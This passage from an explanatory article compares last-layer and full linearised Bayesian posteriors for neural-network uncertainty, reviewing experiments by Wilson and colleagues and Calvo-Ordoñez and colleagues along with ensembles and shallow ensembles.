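| | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full linearised posterior | n³ + n²p | n² |
| Standard last layer | d³ + nd² | d² |
| Projected method | d³ + nd² | d² |
| Projected method with a subset | d³ + kd² | d² |

These figures exclude the derivatives, which require a backward pass for each training point used. Storing them all would be impractical for the CIFAR-10 network in the paper, which has about five million weights and 512 last-layer features. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues instead multiply each vector of derivatives by a random matrix that shortens it while approximately preserving inner products. They do this once, after which a new input needs only its last-layer features.

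Using a subset introduces a further error in the variance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√k and has a bound that does not grow with n (Theorem 3.5). The bound assumes that all inputs lie in a bounded region, so it does not cover the far-away limit. Using a subset can also overestimate the curvature H, and the variance may then fall below that of a standard last layer fitted to all the data. Using the subset only to estimate A avoids this, since Theorem 3.3 holds for any A.

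## Last-layer and full-network posteriors compared in experiments

A full linearised posterior never has less predictive variance than a last-layer posterior with the same prior, but more variance does not necessarily improve predictions. Two ICML 2026 papers tested this and reached opposite conclusions. Wilson and colleagues found no practical difference between the two posteriors. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found that their projected last layer, which widens the prior using derivatives from the earlier layers, consistently beat a standard one.

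Earlier evidence was mixed too. In 2019, Ober and Rasmussen found that Bayesian linear regression on a trained network's features generally did well on standard regression data but needed careful tuning. According to Wilson and colleagues, Brosse and colleagues (2020) found in a comparison without linearisation that last-layer methods performed about as well as a Bayesian treatment of the whole network. Wilson and colleagues also cite Watson and colleagues (2021), who argued that last-layer features can overfit and so limit the uncertainty estimates. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues compared partly random networks with fully random ones under several inference methods and found no systematic benefit from making every weight random. Wilson and colleagues knew of only one earlier direct comparison of the two linearised posteriors, which used a single one-dimensional regression problem.

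### Scoring the two kernels by marginal likelihood

The theory in Wilson and colleagues' paper compares the conjugate kernel, which corresponds to the last layer, with the full neural tangent kernel. The score is the Bayes free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better. For regression with n training labels Y,

F = ½ YᵀC⁻¹Y + ½ ln det C + (n/2) ln 2π, where C = σ0²K + τI.

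Here K is the kernel matrix on the training points and τ is the assumed variance of the label noise. The first term measures how badly the model fits the labels, and the second penalises a model that spreads its probability over many possible labels.

The theorem concerns networks with random, untrained weights. The number of training points and the width of every layer grow in fixed proportion. The labels are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, unrelated to the inputs. The activation function must be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU.

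For labels of this kind, the best possible C is the identity matrix, which gives a free energy per point of (1 + ln 2π)/2, or about 1.42. Both kernels approach this value when the layer width is much larger than the number of training points. The random features of different inputs are then almost orthogonal, so the last-layer kernel matrix is close to the identity, and so is C when the prior variance is 1 − τ. The full kernel does equally well with a suitably rescaled prior variance.

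The two kernels differ when there are far more training points than units in a layer. The rank of the last-layer kernel matrix cannot exceed the number of last-layer features, so in most directions C contains only the assumed noise τ. The free energy per point then tends to 1/(2τ) + ½ ln(2πτ), which is 4.8 for τ = 0.1 and 48.6 for τ = 0.01. The full kernel avoids this because the number of earlier-layer weights grows with the square of the width and still exceeds the number of points. With the right prior variance, its free energy again approaches 1.42.

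Wilson and colleagues find that the full kernel performs better only in this regime, which they note is common in practice. A 50-layer ResNet has 2,048 last-layer features, and ImageNet has about 626 times as many training images.

However, this advantage is little evidence of better uncertainty estimates. The labels are pure noise with a variance of 1, and the full kernel does better because it models the noise that the assumed τ leaves out as a function of the input. With τ set to its true value of 1, either kernel could reach 1.42 by shrinking the prior variance to zero.

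### The comparison after training

Wilson and colleagues then trained networks on squared error and recomputed both free energies, using the trained network's output as the mean of the Gaussian process. Both energies fell during training, and the last-layer kernel ended with the lower one, even where it had started far higher. The same happened on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a range of regression datasets. They conclude that the full kernel's advantage was an artefact of random initialisation.

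The reversal follows from the formula for F. Once the network fits its training labels, the residuals and the first term of F are close to zero, which leaves ½ ln det C. The full kernel equals the last-layer kernel plus a positive semi-definite term, so with the same σ0² and τ it never gives a smaller det C. The last-layer kernel therefore gives the lower free energy on any network that fits its labels closely enough. A model with no uncertainty about its weights would have an even lower free energy, since K = 0 gives the smallest determinant, so a lower free energy in this setting is not evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

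The free energy is more informative with a prior mean of zero, because the prior then doesn't use a mean already fitted to the same labels. Wilson and colleagues report that the first term still fell during training in that case. They also cite a result by Wang and colleagues that, for two-layer networks trained with small enough steps, the eigenvalues of both kernel matrices converge to those at initialisation as the network and dataset grow. This extends Wilson and colleagues' theory only to trained networks whose kernels barely change in training, so the case for the last layer depends mainly on their experiments.

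### Sampling from both posteriors

An exact posterior over all the weights is too expensive for large networks, so Wilson and colleagues draw samples from it by training.

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation η to the trained weights, either in the last layer only or in every layer.
2. Run gradient descent on the linearised network until its outputs on the training inputs match the labels (for regression) or the trained network's logits (for classification).
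3. Repeat with new noise, and use the spread of the resulting predictions as the uncertainty.

Gradient descent removes the part of the noise that affects outputs on the training data and leaves the rest. This gives a sample from the posterior of a model with no observation noise. That posterior has variance only in weight directions that the data do not constrain at all, whereas the Laplace covariance of Kristiadi and colleagues has some variance in every direction.

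The difference matters most for the last layer, which usually has fewer features than there are training points. If the features are linearly independent on the training data, the exact procedure removes all the noise. In the two-unit example network, this would happen with any number of training points, and confidence far from the data would again tend to one. Wilson and colleagues rely on the last-layer features of real networks being almost linearly dependent. They stop gradient descent early, before it removes the noise in the weakest directions.

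On nine standard UCI regression datasets, the last-layer posterior had a lower average negative log-likelihood on seven and the full-network posterior on two. Most of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The clear exception was the Song dataset, where the last-layer posterior scored 0.397 and the full-network posterior 0.646, averaged over three runs.

**Image classification.** Wilson and colleagues scored each input by the variance of the predicted class's probability across ten samples. They computed the AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors, and correctly classified test images from unfamiliar ones. The table gives both AUROCs, in percent, for 50-layer ResNets. The ensemble consists of ten separately trained networks, and training these on ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

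| Training data | Errors, full | Errors, last layer | Errors, ensemble | Unfamiliar, full | Unfamiliar, last layer | Unfamiliar, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0 | 82.6 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 |
| SVHN | 91.0 | 91.5 | 84.7 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 92.5 |
| ImageNet | 81.3 | 81.1 | – | 79.6 | 77.3 | – |

Four smaller networks, trained on MNIST and on photographs of clothing, bring the number of comparisons to eight. Wilson and colleagues conclude that neither posterior was consistently better. But the last layer was better at detecting errors in five of the eight, and the full posterior was better at detecting unfamiliar images in six. The full posterior was better on unfamiliar images in seven when disagreement was measured with an entropy-based measure instead of the variance.

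The largest of these gaps in favour of the full posterior came from LeNet, the small network whose last-layer posterior had still given near-certain predictions on scaled noise in the 2020 experiments. When LeNet was trained on MNIST, its AUROC for unfamiliar images was 96.1% with the full posterior and 92.8% with the last-layer posterior. When it was trained on images of clothing, the figures were 94.6% and 88.7%. A small advantage for the full posterior on unfamiliar inputs would fit the theory, but eight comparisons without error bars aren't enough to establish one.

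Wilson and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Over five runs, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.842 (standard deviation 0.015) with the full posterior and 0.823 (standard deviation 0.025) with the last-layer posterior. They did not test either posterior on unfamiliar text.

The savings in computation were much clearer than any difference in quality.

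| | Time, full | Time, last layer | Memory, full | Memory, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 7.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 22 GB | 11 GB |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.0 hours | 10.7 hours | 66 GB | 15 GB |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 2.55 hours | 0.26 hours | 71 GB | 21 GB |

### Results for the projected last layer

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested their method on five UCI regression datasets, using small ReLU networks and 20 random seeds. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The variational last layer method comes from Harrison and colleagues.

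| | Boston | Concrete | Energy | Power | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard last layer | 2.78 | 3.39 | 0.92 | 2.82 | 1.03 |
| Projected last layer | 2.61 | 3.10 | 0.75 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| Variational last layer | 2.75 | 3.19 | 0.74 | 2.78 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble | 2.48 | 3.15 | 0.94 | 2.75 | 0.98 |

The projected method beat the standard last layer on all five datasets. Its largest gain was 0.29 on Concrete, where it gave the true values a probability density about 1.3 times as high on average (geometric mean). The gains on Boston and Wine are less certain. In the main results, a version fitted to 40% of the training data scores 2.62 on Boston. But in a separate test of subset sizes, the score is 2.83 with 30% of the data and 2.79 with 50%, no better than the standard last layer's 2.78. On Wine, the versions fitted to 30% to 60% of the data also only match the standard last layer. The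 paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The gains were larger on a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses one of five actions and learns only the reward of the action it chose. One action gives a high reward, but only in a small region of possible situations, so a program that becomes certain too early may never discover that reward. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used Thompson sampling, which draws a reward for each action from the model's posterior and takes the action with the highest draw. Regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible choices, was 2.0 to 2.6 times as high with the standard last layer as with the projected method. At the hardest setting, the scores were 55.8 and 21.8.

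For image classification, they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and used the variance of the predicted class's logit to detect unfamiliar images. Compared with a standard last layer, the projected method lowered the expected calibration error from 4.6% to 2.9%. It raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 on house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02. A last-layer Laplace approximation scored 0.84 on house numbers and 0.55 on CIFAR-100. When they trained a network on red wines and tested whether it could detect white ones, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.96.

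These results show that a standard last layer can leave out useful variance, but not that the variance has to come from the earlier layers. The variational method, which also makes only the last layer's weights uncertain, scored 0.95 on the wine test. Its regret at the hardest bandit setting was 24.4, close to the projected method's 21.8, although Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues took the variational bandit figures from Harrison and colleagues rather than rerunning the method. It may do well because it learns its features and its posterior together.

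### Why the two findings are compatible

Wilson and colleagues compare the last layer with all the layers of the same linearised network, whereas Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues mainly compare two last-layer posteriors with different priors. None of the latter's result tables includes the full linearised posterior. The tables do include other approximate posteriors over all the weights, such as SWAG, but these require different training, so comparisons with them do not isolate the effect of the earlier layers. The wider prior could help even if the full posterior adds nothing beyond it.

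Tuning may explain much of the remaining difference. In Wilson and colleagues' method, multiplying the prior variance by a constant multiplies every predictive variance by the same constant, so the scale can be tuned after sampling. For regression, they chose the scale separately for each posterior to minimise calibration error on validation data. For the log-likelihood on images, they chose it using 2,000 images set aside from the test set. If the earlier layers mainly make all the variances larger, tuning the scale gives the last-layer posterior the same increase.

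Their settings suggest that the last layer did need a larger scale. The table gives the values of η they used for three small demonstrations.

| Demonstration | η, full | η, last layer | Ratio of prior variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a cubic curve | √200 | √2,000 | 10 |
| Classifying three clusters | 12 | 27 | 5.1 |
| Classifying two crescents | 30 | 80 | 7.1 |

They chose these values partly to make the plots clear, so the ratios are only rough. For the image classifiers, the listed settings include a parameter γ, apparently the initial scale of the noise. In seven of the eight cases, γ is 10 to 100 times larger for the last layer than for the full network, and for ImageNet the two are equal.

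Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues estimated or tuned the noise variance on validation data for regression and fixed it at 0.1 for CIFAR-10, but they report no tuning of the prior variance. Their comparison therefore doesn't test whether a wider prior could make up for the standard last layer's missing variance. In the two-weight example of the previous section, a wider prior was enough to reproduce the full posterior exactly. A standard last layer with its own tuned prior variance would be the natural control.

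The choice of metric matters as well. Because AUROC ignores scale, it cannot detect a variance that is too small by the same factor everywhere. Suppose a last-layer posterior gives two familiar inputs logit variances of 0.1 and 0.2 and an unfamiliar input 0.4, while a full posterior gives each of them ten times as much. Ranking by logit variance separates the inputs perfectly in both cases. But if the mean logit of the unfamiliar input is 2, the probit formula gives it a confidence of 0.87 with the last layer and 0.78 with the full posterior. (With the variance of the predicted probability, which Wilson and colleagues use, a common factor can change the order when the variances are large, because probabilities cannot leave the range from 0 to 1.)

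Ranking does reveal differences in the pattern of the variance. In the example of feature collapse, the last layer gives the same variance to (1, 0) and (1, 5), so its AUROC is 50%, while the full posterior separates them perfectly. If the unfamiliar images in Wilson and colleagues' tests had often been like this, the full posterior would have scored clearly higher. Their results are therefore good evidence that, on ordinary datasets, the earlier layers do little to change which inputs look uncertain, but weak evidence about the absolute size of the variance.

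The absolute size of the logit variance determines confidence far from the data, and neither paper tests inputs that far away. Wilson and colleagues' plots of the clusters and crescents extend only one unit beyond the training data, and they show networks with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues test on ordinary images, wines and held-out data. In the two-unit example with ten training points at each location, the far-away confidence is 0.965. Increasing the logit variance tenfold would lower it to 0.741 without changing any ranking by variance.

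### Ensembles as a yardstick

Both papers include deep ensembles, which Wilson and colleagues call the gold standard and consider the strongest method in their image experiments, though their support for this depends on the measure. Their ensemble was worse than the last-layer posterior at detecting errors on CIFAR-100 and SVHN when they used the variance of the predicted probability. With the entropy-based measure, it was better than both linearised posteriors at detecting unfamiliar images on all three datasets where they trained a ResNet-50 ensemble. On SVHN, the AUROC was 95.7% for the ensemble, 93.5% for the full posterior and 90.6% for the last layer. Training the CIFAR-10 ensemble took almost 48 hours.

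Their log-likelihood score uses the same trained network's output as the mean prediction for every method, so it leaves out the benefit an ensemble gets from averaging its members' predictions. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment includes this benefit, and the ensemble's negative log-likelihood there was 0.47, compared with 0.56 for the projected method. Both had an AUROC of 0.65 on CIFAR-100. On house numbers, the ensemble's AUROC of 0.80 had a standard error of 0.20, so the result was too variable to interpret. The ensemble did better than the projected method on three of the regression datasets and worse on two.

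Both linearised posteriors describe only small changes to one network, so Wilson and colleagues' finding that the last layer is sufficient applies only to that local description. Gillis and Trappenberg write in their survey that only methods that train several complete networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates, because these methods can find separate solutions. They also cite experiments with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the exact posterior but needs much more computation. These experiments confirm that approximations requiring little computation often differ substantially from the exact posterior, so comparing two of them with each other can't show how far both are from it.

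### Training the features for uncertainty

Research on atomic simulation suggests another way to improve a last-layer method. In these simulations, a neural network predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, and the forces are computed from the energy's derivatives. In *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026) study networks with one shared body and many alternative last layers, and use the spread of the last layers' outputs as the uncertainty. They train all the last layers together with the body, using a loss that measures the accuracy of both the predictions and the error estimates.

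Joint training improved calibration compared with both a last-layer Laplace approximation and an ensemble of separately initialised networks. Schäfer and colleagues multiply the uncertainty estimates by a scale factor fitted to validation data, even for the jointly trained networks, which hardly need it. The advantage over Laplace must therefore come from the features or the pattern of variation among the last layers, both of which joint training changes, rather than from a better overall scale.

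The method takes a lot of computation when the loss includes the uncertainty of the forces, because each training step then requires the derivatives of every last layer's output. A faster alternative is to train an ordinary network, sample a set of last layers from its Laplace posterior and then fine-tune the whole model. Schäfer and colleagues report that the resulting model is almost as well calibrated as one trained from scratch and takes up to 96% less time to train.

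The atomic simulations suggest that, even when only the last layer varies, the quality of the uncertainty estimates may depend on whether training prepared the features for uncertainty estimation. This would qualify Wilson and colleagues' view that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features.
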